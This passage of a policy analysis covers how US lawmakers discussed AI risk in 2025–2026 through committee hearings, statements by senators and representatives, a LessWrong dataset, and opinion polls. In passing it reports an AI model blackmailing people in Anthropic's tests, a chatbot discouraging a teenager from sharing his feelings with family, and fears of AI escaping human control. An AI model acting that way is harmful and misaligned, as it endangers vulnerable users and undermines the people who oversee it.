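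The witnesses also influenced what members asked. Krishnamoorthi's example came from an Anthropic experiment, Dunn's from Clark's newsletter, and Tokuda's from Beall's testimony. Krishnamoorthi mentioned a previous meeting with Clark, and Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again." So at least some of this interest resulted from patient work by people in the field, and it may have gone no deeper than the briefings. Still, members receive far more briefings than they can use, and these members chose to spend their few minutes of questioning on this subject.

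Locating the danger in Chinese models also makes withholding chips and building faster seem like the natural response. Clark encouraged this when he said of the risks, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He may well have believed it, but he also represented a company that competes with Chinese developers. Some members saw the same danger in American systems. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn both asked about alarming behavior in Anthropic's tests, and Tokuda's second question covered a loss of control by the United States itself. But no member directly followed up on Beall's suggestion of talks with Beijing about superintelligence.

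### The Commerce hearing of May 8

Members didn't always raise loss of control when they discussed rivalry with China. The Senate Commerce Committee had hardly touched on it at a hearing seven weeks earlier. The committee announced in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance. All four witnesses ran companies that build AI or supply the chips and data centers it needs. In the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opened by complaining that President Biden's order on AI had cast the technology as "dangerous and opaque."

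Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, found "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks, zero of existential risks." He is not a neutral observer, since he worries about these risks himself, and he paraphrases most of the senators for comic effect. But a more sober summary, Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), supports his finding. Its list of topics that senators and witnesses discussed includes export controls, energy, privacy, deepfakes, copyright, the workforce and wireless connections, but not catastrophic risk.

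The exceptions were slight. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, mentioned his worries about the Terminator and Skynet, joked that he slept better "knowing that you guys are behind the wheel", and then asked what the government should do to win the race. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Sam Altman about the singularity, the point at which AI starts to build its own successors and the future becomes impossible to predict. Altman said, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that he was excited and that people should approach it with humility and some caution. A witness, Brad Smith of Microsoft, made the clearest reference to a catastrophe. When Cruz asked about rules for exporting chips, Smith mentioned misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

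The word "race" also had a narrower meaning than in Beall's testimony. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* quotes Smith saying that the winner would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world." That is a race for customers, and nobody on the panel described any other kind. After the hearing, Cruz used the word "catastrophic" to describe what would happen if China won, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

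Near-term harms got only somewhat more attention. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, cited a private estimate that AI could affect "upwards of 70% of jobs" and asked Altman how the industry would lessen the impact. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked how to protect children from having AI friends, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about deepfakes. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware questioned Altman about OpenAI's reorganization and the commitments in its charter, according to her office (*Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025). These were single questions in a long hearing about chips and electricity. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential."

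The witnesses disagreed about even a modest proposal for oversight. Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop AI standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records three of the executives answering yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Mowshowitz concluded that most of Congress had no interest in preventing human extinction, but added that this could change rapidly and that he expected it to. The June hearing seems to support his prediction, but it involved different people in a different chamber, so the two hearings could have differed as they did without any senator changing their mind.

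### The parents' hearing of September 16

In September, Hawley chaired what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Megan Garcia testified that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the service Character.AI. One had acted as his romantic partner, and some had posed as therapists. Matthew Raine said that his 16-year-old son, Adam, had first used ChatGPT for help with homework and later confided in it, and that it had discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

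A third parent, who testified as Jane Doe, had limited her son's screen time and kept him off social media. He was living in a treatment center when she testified. She said that Character.AI had forced her lawsuit into private arbitration, arguing that a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15 capped the company's liability at $100.

The senators' responses mostly fit the account based on child safety and populism. Hawley attributed the companies' conduct to "profit" and asked Doe about the messages her son had received. Richard Durbin asked the parents what warning signs they had noticed and promoted his bill on company liability. Blumenthal compared a harmful chatbot to a car with defective brakes. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked every witness to name one measure that would help. Blackburn read out her office telephone number and dared Mark Zuckerberg to call it. Peter Welch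 thanked the parents but asked no questions.

Klobuchar asked whether any panelist thought Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and none did. No senator brought up extinction, loss of control or China during the main round of questions.

Hawley and Blumenthal had other worries about AI too. Thirteen days after the hearing, they introduced their bill on testing for superintelligence and loss of control. Blumenthal had hinted at these worries in the hearing, when he mentioned "a whole range of dangers and risks" that he and Hawley had tried to address, and then said that harm to children demanded action of its own. He was speaking in front of three grieving parents, so a speech about runaway AI would have been badly out of place.

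Some of the parents' requests were close to what Beall wanted. Doe called for safety testing and outside certification before AI products reach the public. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of testing for the model his son used into one week to beat its competitors. Parents and people who fear superintelligence could therefore both support a general rule that companies must test AI before releasing it. The tests would have little in common, since checking how a chatbot talks to an unhappy teenager reveals almost nothing about whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

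The hearing also had quick results. Two days later Hawley demanded documents from five companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), and six weeks later he introduced the GUARD Act.

### The Oversight hearing of September 17

The next afternoon, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. No member asked about chatbots that harm children, although the parents had testified in the Senate the day before. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), shows six members asking questions over two rounds. Their questions, sorted the same way as those from June, also number 41.

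| Member | China | Loss of control | Jobs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mace (R) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| McGuire (R) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Burlison (R) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Crane (R) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Brown (D) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Subramanyam (D) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **11** | **15** |

Jobs ranked slightly ahead of China in hearings, and members of both parties pressed the subject. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he had expected to meet laid-off federal workers at a job fair in his district but met even more computing students and graduates who could not find work. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, recalled the advice that coal miners should learn to code and wondered what those miners were thinking now. Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads a technology trade group, said AI would create new jobs and workers could retrain. Crane answered that many people's education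 was going to be "worthless."

All five questions on loss of control came from Republicans, and none of them mentioned China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the hearing, brought up AGI and the singularity in her opening statement. She later asked Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, how soon the singularity would come and what worried him most about it. Hammond expected something like it within the decade. His main concern was "that we lose control in some manner", either of the AI systems or of how widely dangerous abilities spread. Mace took this to mean the hacking of medical records or of power grids everywhere.

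Eric Burlison of Missouri called AI one of his favorite topics and submitted an article about a Google system that designs algorithms. He also read out a passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicts that the first machine smarter than any human will be the last invention people need to make. Burlison left out the condition at the end of Good's sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He then asked about recent progress in self-improving AI, and later compared AI to the tractor.

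In the second round, though, he asked how anyone could give AI values when people can't agree about free speech. Hammond said this was an unsolved problem.

John McGuire of Virginia mistakenly thought Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026, and asked the other witnesses when they expected it. He later asked how superintelligence might help solve the energy problem. Members asked most of the five questions out of curiosity. Only two, Mace's about Hammond's biggest concern and Burlison's about values, were about something going wrong.

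These Republicans are still evidence against the view that members talked about advanced AI only to attack technology companies, since none of them was looking for a reason to restrain the industry. Mace agreed with the trade group that differing state laws make it hard for companies to operate, Burlison worried about overregulation in Europe, and McGuire, asked to consider the environmental impact of data centers, said, "I want to win." But none of them proposed slowing AI down because of what they had heard, which is almost as strong evidence against the opposing view.

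### How far the setting explains the questions

Several members asked about losing control of AI in the June and September 17 hearings, where a witness warned about it. Members hardly raised the subject on May 8 and September 16, when no witness warned about it. The choice of witnesses probably explains much of this difference, but a chair who is already interested in the subject is also more likely to invite a witness who will warn about it. Four hearings are too few to separate the two effects.

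The choice of which AI risks to emphasize doesn't follow party lines neatly. At the Oversight hearing, the Democrats' witness was Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She described herself as "far more skeptical of AGI" and of existential threats in the foreseeable future, and steered the discussion toward discrimination, fraud and privacy. Hammond, whom the Republicans had invited, warned about loss of control. He also cited Clark's June testimony to another committee about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

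State committees also pay limited attention to large-scale harm. In a 2026 study, 13 percent of their reports mentioned cyberattack, weapons or mass harm. That figure isn't directly comparable with the China committee's, where one question in seven was about loss of control. A report can mention many subjects, while a member gets only a few questions, and the study's category is broader because it includes ordinary cyberattacks.

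Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat who sits on both House panels, offers a small test of how much the setting affects what members ask. At the China committee, where most of her colleagues asked about chips and spying, she asked three questions, all about workers. At the Oversight hearing she asked again how to prepare workers for AI, and how to stop it from deepening racial inequality. She heard Beall, Clark and Hammond warn about systems that people might not be able to control, but asked none of them about it.

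## What members said outside hearings

Members choose their subjects in speeches, articles, interviews and posts, without a chair or witness steering them, but they also choose their audience.

### A dataset covering every member

The largest collection of these statements is the dataset behind *What Washington Says About AGI*, which a user called zroe1 posted on the forum LessWrong on January 16, 2026. The project cost about $300 and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. To separate existential risk from fear of China, the scoring instructions specified a risk to humanity and "not just the US".

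Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. That leaves about 380 members who were quoted, far more than the 256 whom the NOTUS editor sorted by attitude, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a statement.

The post lists 21 members as "AGI-pilled", slang for people who take the prospect of AGI seriously. The table groups them by the label the author gave each one.

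| Author's label | Republicans | Democrats and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about safety | 2 | 9 |
| Somewhat or possibly concerned | 2 | 1 |
| Not clearly concerned, and mostly focused on China | 6 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **11** |

The parties were equally aware of AGI but differed in how worried they were about it. The 14 members in the first two rows make up less than 3 percent of Congress.

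Brad Sherman compared the arrival of a more intelligent species to the arrival of modern humans, which "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, said he had become much more worried over five years because evolution often produces deceptive strategies and AI algorithms might evolve similarly.

Other entries are much weaker. Brett Guthrie's quotation compares winning "the war for AI" to keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency, and doesn't mention AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, is quoted on people using AI to create pandemics, which is a catastrophic risk but doesn't involve losing control of AI.

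The post's list of members doesn't fully match the hearings described earlier. It describes Eric Burlison as "only concerned about losing an AI race to China", but at the September 17 hearing he asked how anyone could give AI values and didn't ask about China. The list omits Neal Dunn, who asked whether he should worry about Claude's blackmail, and Ritchie Torres, who predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the century.

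The dataset can't show whether concern grew in 2025, because the post sets no start date for the statements it collects. Its quotation from Senator Richard Blumenthal comes from a 2023 hearing, according to the text his office published. Its only evidence for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Politicians' loose vocabulary is another source of error. When Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, published an essay on AI in June 2025, his office announced it as a warning about "existential risks", but the risks were to "America's economy and collective well-being". A model that scores members' concern about existential risk could easily count this as concern about extinction.

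For *What Washington Says About AGI*, the author checked the post's quotations against their sources and a sample of the scores by eye. GPT-4o gives a probability to each possible score, and the author used those probabilities to average the scores instead of taking only the most likely one. Averaging reduces random noise but doesn't correct for misinterpreted quotations. In the comments, the author called the scoring "pretty noisy" and agreed that a second round of checking would have been useful. The list is useful for finding members worth reading, but its totals are rough.

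### Josh Hawley

The dataset lists Sen. Josh Hawley as concerned about safety and quotes one sentence from his September 4, 2025, speech at the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly gathering of the populist right in Washington: "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to overcome limits such as aging and death. According to *ICYMI* (2025), from his office, Hawley objected that this ideal "rejects the common man's worth" and that AI was entrenching people who were already the most powerful in the world. UnHerd (2025) reported that he warned of "a new kind of caste system" in which genetically modified humans would rule over everyone else. He feared that people would hold this power, but did not warn that AI might escape human control.

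Hawley's speech began with power, and much of its argument was about work. He predicted that millions of Americans would lose their jobs, and his first remedy was to reserve most jobs for humans, including all driving of cars and trucks. He discussed children later, although he called protecting them "our lodestar".

Twenty-five days before he and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, Hawley also said he wanted the government to inspect the most advanced AI systems so that it could understand what "the tech titans" planned to build. This suggests that he supported the bill more out of distrust of the companies than fear of extinction.

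Hawley put children and household costs first in an interview for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*. He said that talking to parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress must act. He wanted Republicans to keep AI data centers from raising people's electricity bills, and objected to chatbots that challenge religious beliefs.

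In February 2026 he put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. At an Axios event that year he called child safety "the biggest thing immediately". These views are compatible, since one harm may be larger and the other more urgent. He did not put extinction first on either occasion.

### Bernie Sanders

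Sanders began with workers too. In a July 2025 Gizmodo interview, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he said that companies had kept almost all the gains from 50 years of rising productivity and would probably keep the gains from AI. "That to me is the most important issue," he said, before turning to mental health and loneliness.

Sanders discussed loss of control only when the interviewer asked what the experts he had spoken to thought. He said that very knowledgeable people, one of whom he had just spoken to, feared "human beings will not be able to control the technology", and he called this the doomsday scenario. By contrast, he gave his own opinion on job losses, saying he tended to agree with those who expected them to be massive.

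A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*, suggested that Sanders was now one of the most prominent politicians to have expressed worries about existential risk. This somewhat overstated his position, because he had mostly reported other people's worries, though he had also said, "This is not science fiction."

By the end of the year, Sanders was raising the risk of humans losing control to AI without being prompted. In the first paragraph of his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he mentioned a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He then asked who should be in charge of AI, naming five billionaires, and repeated his staff's estimate of job losses. His remaining questions were about democracy, friendship, the environment, war and, last, human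 control of the planet. He had recently held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist who warns of extinction, and he cited Hinton's view that AI would become smarter than humans.

On CNN on December 28, Sanders said the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept", according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*. He then called for serious thought about a moratorium on new data centers, citing jobs and the motives of billionaires and asking, "What are they going to do when people have no jobs?" Loss of control had become a regular part of his comments on AI, but it was not yet his main reason for considering a moratorium. His February 2026 Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, still began with the economy and attributed the fear of superintelligence to "some very knowledgeable people".

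### Murphy, Lieu and Beyer

In his essay of June 16, 2025, Murphy put jobs and culture first. He argued that companies were racing to release "job-killing AGI" and that the country would "rot from the inside out" without protection from it. He rejected the argument that regulation would let China win, a stance Axios (2025) described as unpopular in Washington at the time. He wanted to beat China, "but not at any cost", because he thought a country that destroyed its own jobs and values would have lost anyway.

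When Murphy talks about destruction, he doesn't always mean extinction. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to carry out a large cyberattack with little human help, he wrote, "This is going to destroy us—sooner than we think", according to Common Dreams. He could have meant cyberattacks, unemployment or something worse. He was more specific in a speech in Paris that year, warning of lost jobs, isolated young people and the collapse of democracies (*Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*). The dataset describes Murphy as "somewhat" concerned about safety, which seems about right.

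Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, listed three kinds of AI in a talk that his office announced on November 17 in *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (2025). He started with AI that can destroy the world, followed by AI that can kill individuals and AI that can cause many other significant harms. In 2023 he had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

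But Lieu may not have meant superintelligence when he spoke of destroying the world. He used the same first category in a 2023 speech, and the example reported in Beverly Hills Courier's *Rep. Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech* (2023) was the military's automated weapons. In a June article, *AI isn’t just standing by. It’s doing things — without guardrails* (2025), Lieu warned about AI agents, systems that take actions for users or "potentially against" them.

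Lieu's arguments for legislation were also more concrete than his list. In 2024 he told Politico that fear of advanced models was not enough, and that he would need to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop", according to the excerpt in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. In his November talk, he compared AI to the medicines containing antifreeze that killed more than 100 people in the 1930s and led to the modern Food and Drug Administration. On December 3 he said he could accept preemption if the federal law set a reasonable standard. He pointed to state laws, including ones on child safety and synthetic media, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

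Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in his seventies who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, came closest to making loss of control his central concern. He told Annandale Today that he was getting "ever more scared about AI" and that the race to be first might be "the race to be the first to lose control." *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes him arguing that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. The bills that ALXnow lists for him are modest by comparison, including ones on transparency for large AI models, how federal agencies manage AI risk, and AI's environmental impact.

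The dataset's author cites Foster, Lieu and Beyer as evidence that members who understand the technology fear it. Three people are too few to establish this, though it may be true, and they differ on what they fear and what they would do about it.

### Admission or hype

The populism in these statements starts from the claim that the people who own AI companies want money and power, and that the public should judge what they say and build with that in mind. This reasoning is useful for judging a company's claim that its product is safe, but less useful when the head of a company says that its product might kill everyone.

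Someone who distrusts the owners of AI companies can take their warnings about extinction as an admission. Sellers normally play down the dangers of their products, so if even they are frightened, the danger must be serious. The same person can also take the warnings as hype, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment, and frightened legislators might pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Distrust alone can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on whether the warning helps or hurts the company.

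Sanders treats company leaders' warnings about AI as admissions. When he proposed banning superintelligence in September 2026, he argued that it would be "irresponsible" to let company leaders continue if they acknowledged losing control of their technology, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, has similarly argued that people who helped create AI call it an existential threat and "we might want to listen."

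Beyer was skeptical at first when Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a six-month pause in AI development. In April 2023, he told TMZ (2023) that Musk and other technology leaders were mainly trying to hold back their competitors, and he complained that they hadn't explained any specific risks. The White House's draft order of November 2025 made a similar accusation against the people behind California's law.

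Both readings appear in Murphy's June essay. He wrote that every executive he met had "admitted" to building "a machine that they could not understand or control". He also dismissed the industry's talk of ethical AI as "whitewash" and its warnings about losing to China as part of a fraud. These positions can be consistent, because talk of ethics and China helps the companies avoid regulation, while admitting that they can't control their machines would seem to invite it.

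But such an admission can also help a company. When Murphy reacted to Anthropic's report on the cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports the exchange. Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the matter too.

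Hawley and Sanders both quoted the prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which Sanders attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both treated it as a damaging admission, but such forecasts also advertise AI to employers who want smaller payrolls, which politicians seldom mention.

Sanders relied partly on Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI as an independent scientist. Hinton's warnings support Sanders's argument better than those of executives Sanders otherwise distrusts, because Hinton has nothing to sell.

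### Populism on the right and the left

Hawley was one of many speakers who attacked the AI industry at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) listed attacks on the tech right first among its themes. According to UnHerd, Silicon Valley had allied with Trump in the 2024 campaign, so populists who had long attacked large technology companies now found them in their own coalition.

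Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, used the strongest language, calling AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". Michael Toscano, who runs a project on technology and families, said beating China did not justify sacrificing children's futures, and suggested an alliance with labor unions. Steve Bannon said AI had "a downside that nobody understands". *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* excerpts these remarks from a report in The Verge.

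Miller later wrote that his talk had covered extinction risk in some detail. But he isn't a member of Congress, and he already belonged to the AI safety community, as a commenter on the excerpts pointed out. Among the members who spoke, Hawley talked about power, work and children. In the Daily Signal's account, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Riley Moore talked about factories and working families, not AI. The conference therefore shows that a Republican could win applause by attacking AI companies, but is weak evidence that Republican members feared extinction.

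Left-wing populists make a similar argument in different terms. Sanders sees the central injustice as a few billionaires owning the technology and taking the gains. Hawley also talks about ownership, but he adds religious and national arguments. He says that people are "creatures—not gods" and that the industry's ambitions threaten the American way of life. The table compares the two senators' positions in 2025 and early 2026.

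| Subject | Hawley | Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Reserve most for humans; make companies report layoffs caused by AI | A 32-hour week with no loss of pay |
| State AI laws | Keep them | Criticizes Trump's plan to block them |
| Data centers | Stop them from raising electricity bills | A moratorium on building them |
| Chatbots and young people | Ban AI companions for minors | Study the effects, then stop any serious harm |
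| The most advanced AI | Government inspection | Slow development down |

Hawley and Sanders agree on most of their targets, and especially on leaving states free to act while Congress does not. Their remedies for job losses conflict more than their shared anger suggests. Hawley wants to stop machines from taking certain jobs, whereas Sanders would let machines do more of the work if workers benefited. Hawley said Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers was "getting at" a real concern, which falls well short of supporting it.

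Each side also has members or allies who find talk of superintelligence unhelpful. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, warned in November 2025 of "a massive economic bubble" in AI, according to The Independent. A bubble bursts when a technology earns less than investors hoped, while the fear of superintelligence usually assumes that the technology will exceed all expectations. AI could go through a bubble and later succeed, as railroads and the internet did, but a speech that leads with one possibility makes the other harder to explain.

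Commenters on the right who discussed the conference disagreed about how long the hostility to AI expressed there would last. One argued that many of the complaints were about AI systems with liberal views, so a company could satisfy the critics by building a conservative one. Miller replied that such skeptics had probably talked to few Trump supporters. The skeptic's argument applies to some of the speeches, but a conservative chatbot would not resolve Hawley's complaints about lost jobs and dead teenagers.

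### Belief and choice of audience

Some of these politicians openly discuss what they could gain politically. Murphy told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it. Hawley urged Republicans to see the political rewards of skepticism about AI. Axios describes both men as possible presidential candidates in 2028. In 2026 Hawley attacked the direction of AI at a gala for about 500 people, held by a think tank with close ties to Vice President Vance. American Compass carried an account that interpreted the speech as an implicit criticism of Vance.

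This fits Leicht's view that politicians attach AI to causes they already have. That view explains their choice of subject well, but it doesn't show that they are insincere, because a politician can have a genuine worry and also notice that it is popular. Hawley's account of meeting the parents is believable, though he also had political reasons to tell it.

Sanders probably believes that loss of control is a real danger, though he put jobs first in 2025. A statement that annoys the speaker's own supporters is better evidence of belief than one that pleases them. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", where many think the companies exaggerate what AI can do. The comments did win Sanders admirers among people who fear extinction, but few votes were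 at stake. The largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people.

The evidence for Beyer's sincerity is also good. While studying AI, he went from suspecting the motives of people who warned about it to repeating some of their warnings. Lieu's record is harder to interpret. For years he has listed the destruction of the world first among AI's risks, which suggests he believes it is possible, but he refused to legislate on advanced models without a clearer account of the harm.

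*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes an April 2026 House Oversight subcommittee roundtable as taking "a turn toward the existential". Eli Crane, who had asked mostly about jobs at the September hearing, now asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Members may have spoken more freely because fewer people were watching, but the change may also reflect the seven months since that hearing and the news that Anthropic was limiting access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Mark Beall, who had warned the China committee about superintelligence in June 2025, was on the panel.

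## What polls and message experiments found

Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy both expected skepticism about AI to win votes. Polls can show whether they had good reason to expect this, and whether voters cared about extinction as well as jobs and children. But polls are only indirect evidence of what concerned Congress, because a member may never have seen a given poll, may worry more about a few thousand primary voters than about the whole country, or may disagree with the public.

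### Concern and salience

Most polls on AI measure concern, or whether an issue worries people when a pollster raises it. Salience, or how highly people rank an issue against others, matters more to a politician. Someone who worries about AI but votes on the price of groceries gives a member of Congress little reason to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on political science research to argue that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on low-salience issues, and that campaigns can change policy by making the public care more about an issue.

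Many voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not treat it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. That is roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among voters in general. Those who expected extinction but ranked AI lower may have thought it was far off or impossible to prevent, or may have answered without much thought.

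AI was a low priority for the public in 2025 as well. In a June survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First later polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. This seems to show a change, but asking about the next five years favors a new technology over today's problems, and an issue can more easily make a list of top concerns than a voter's top two.

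AI's low salience makes it less likely that voters pushed Congress to act on near-term harms. If few people ranked AI highly in 2025, the chatbot bills probably resulted more from the parents who testified, the advocacy groups and the members' own opinions than from public demand. Low salience also weakens the argument that members who talked about extinction must have been sincere because the subject loses votes. Few voters were choosing candidates based on AI, so a member could talk about extinction with little risk of losing votes.

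### What worried people in 2025

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60 percent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57 percent about AI causing mass unemployment. Among parents, 52 percent would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and about two-thirds would worry about a romance. The survey preceded the news of Adam Raine's death in August. Its main figures pool all five countries, so they are limited evidence about American politics.

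A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults from August 13–18, 2025, is better evidence about Americans because Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than letting people volunteer. The figures below come from Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) and the Reuters story in Our Today, *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2025). The last row comes from Quartz.

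| Worry or belief about AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| People could use it to stir up political chaos | 77% |
| It will put too many people out of work permanently | 71% |
| It will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately can't control | 67% |
| People will give up human relationships for AI companions | About two-thirds |
| It needs too much electricity | 61% |
| It could put the future of humankind at risk | 58% |

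Near-term harms top this list, but the differences are small, and a majority also saw a risk to humankind. The item on uncontrollable consequences sounds like loss of control, but some who agreed with it may have been thinking of the job market or the spread of false news. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* puts concern about loss-of-control scenarios at around 60 percent in several polls, about the same as Seismic's figures for jobs and relationships. People can agree with every item on such a list, so these polls show that Americans had many worries about AI but not which ones they would put first.

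In the same poll, 68 percent also wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety and 61 percent for economic stability, with majorities in both parties. "Public safety" could mean protection from a chatbot, a cyberattack or a pandemic, so members of Congress could cite the result in support of almost any AI bill.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in April that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers did not expect to lose their own jobs. According to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 56 percent expected fewer jobs overall, while 21 percent feared for their own. By March 2026 the figures had risen to 70 and 30 percent. The share who fear for their own jobs may be the better guide to political pressure, because a worker who expects to be laid off is more likely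 to vote on the issue than one who expects it to happen to strangers.

### Polls on children and state laws

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life that opposes preemption, polled voters on the bills Congress was considering. Michael Toscano, who attacked the AI industry at the National Conservatism Conference, co-wrote its reports.

The Institute for Family Studies used neutral wording in its poll on the state-law moratorium. On June 18, 2025, less than two weeks before the Senate vote, the institute and the polling firm YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation "that would block states from regulating AI for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55 percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure. Among Trump voters, 44 percent opposed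 it, compared with 65 percent of Harris voters. A Republican senator who voted for the moratorium would therefore have gone against the views of many Trump voters, but more than half of Trump voters were either in favor or undecided.

In September the Institute for Family Studies asked 2,000 voting-age Americans whether Congress should give higher priority to preventing states from passing AI laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or to passing guardrails to protect children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90 percent chose the guardrails, as did 89 percent of Trump voters.

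This question was much less neutral than the one in June. It set the interests of technology companies against the suicide of children, and few people would choose the companies. The two goals are also compatible. Trump's December order proposed to override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety, and the poll can't show how many of the 90 percent would have supported that combination. It also can't show that voters put children ahead of extinction, because extinction risk wasn't one of the options.

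The same poll found about nine in ten people in favor of banning chatbots from sexual conversations with minors and of letting families sue when an AI product contributes to a child's suicide or addiction. The questions' sympathetic wording may have raised these numbers, but support that broad would still make senators nervous about opposing a children's bill.

The institute's most useful comparison came in January 2026, in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026). Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and in six states, five of them Republican. They described five things an AI system might do and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties. The national results follow.

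| What the AI system does | Support for major fines or penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

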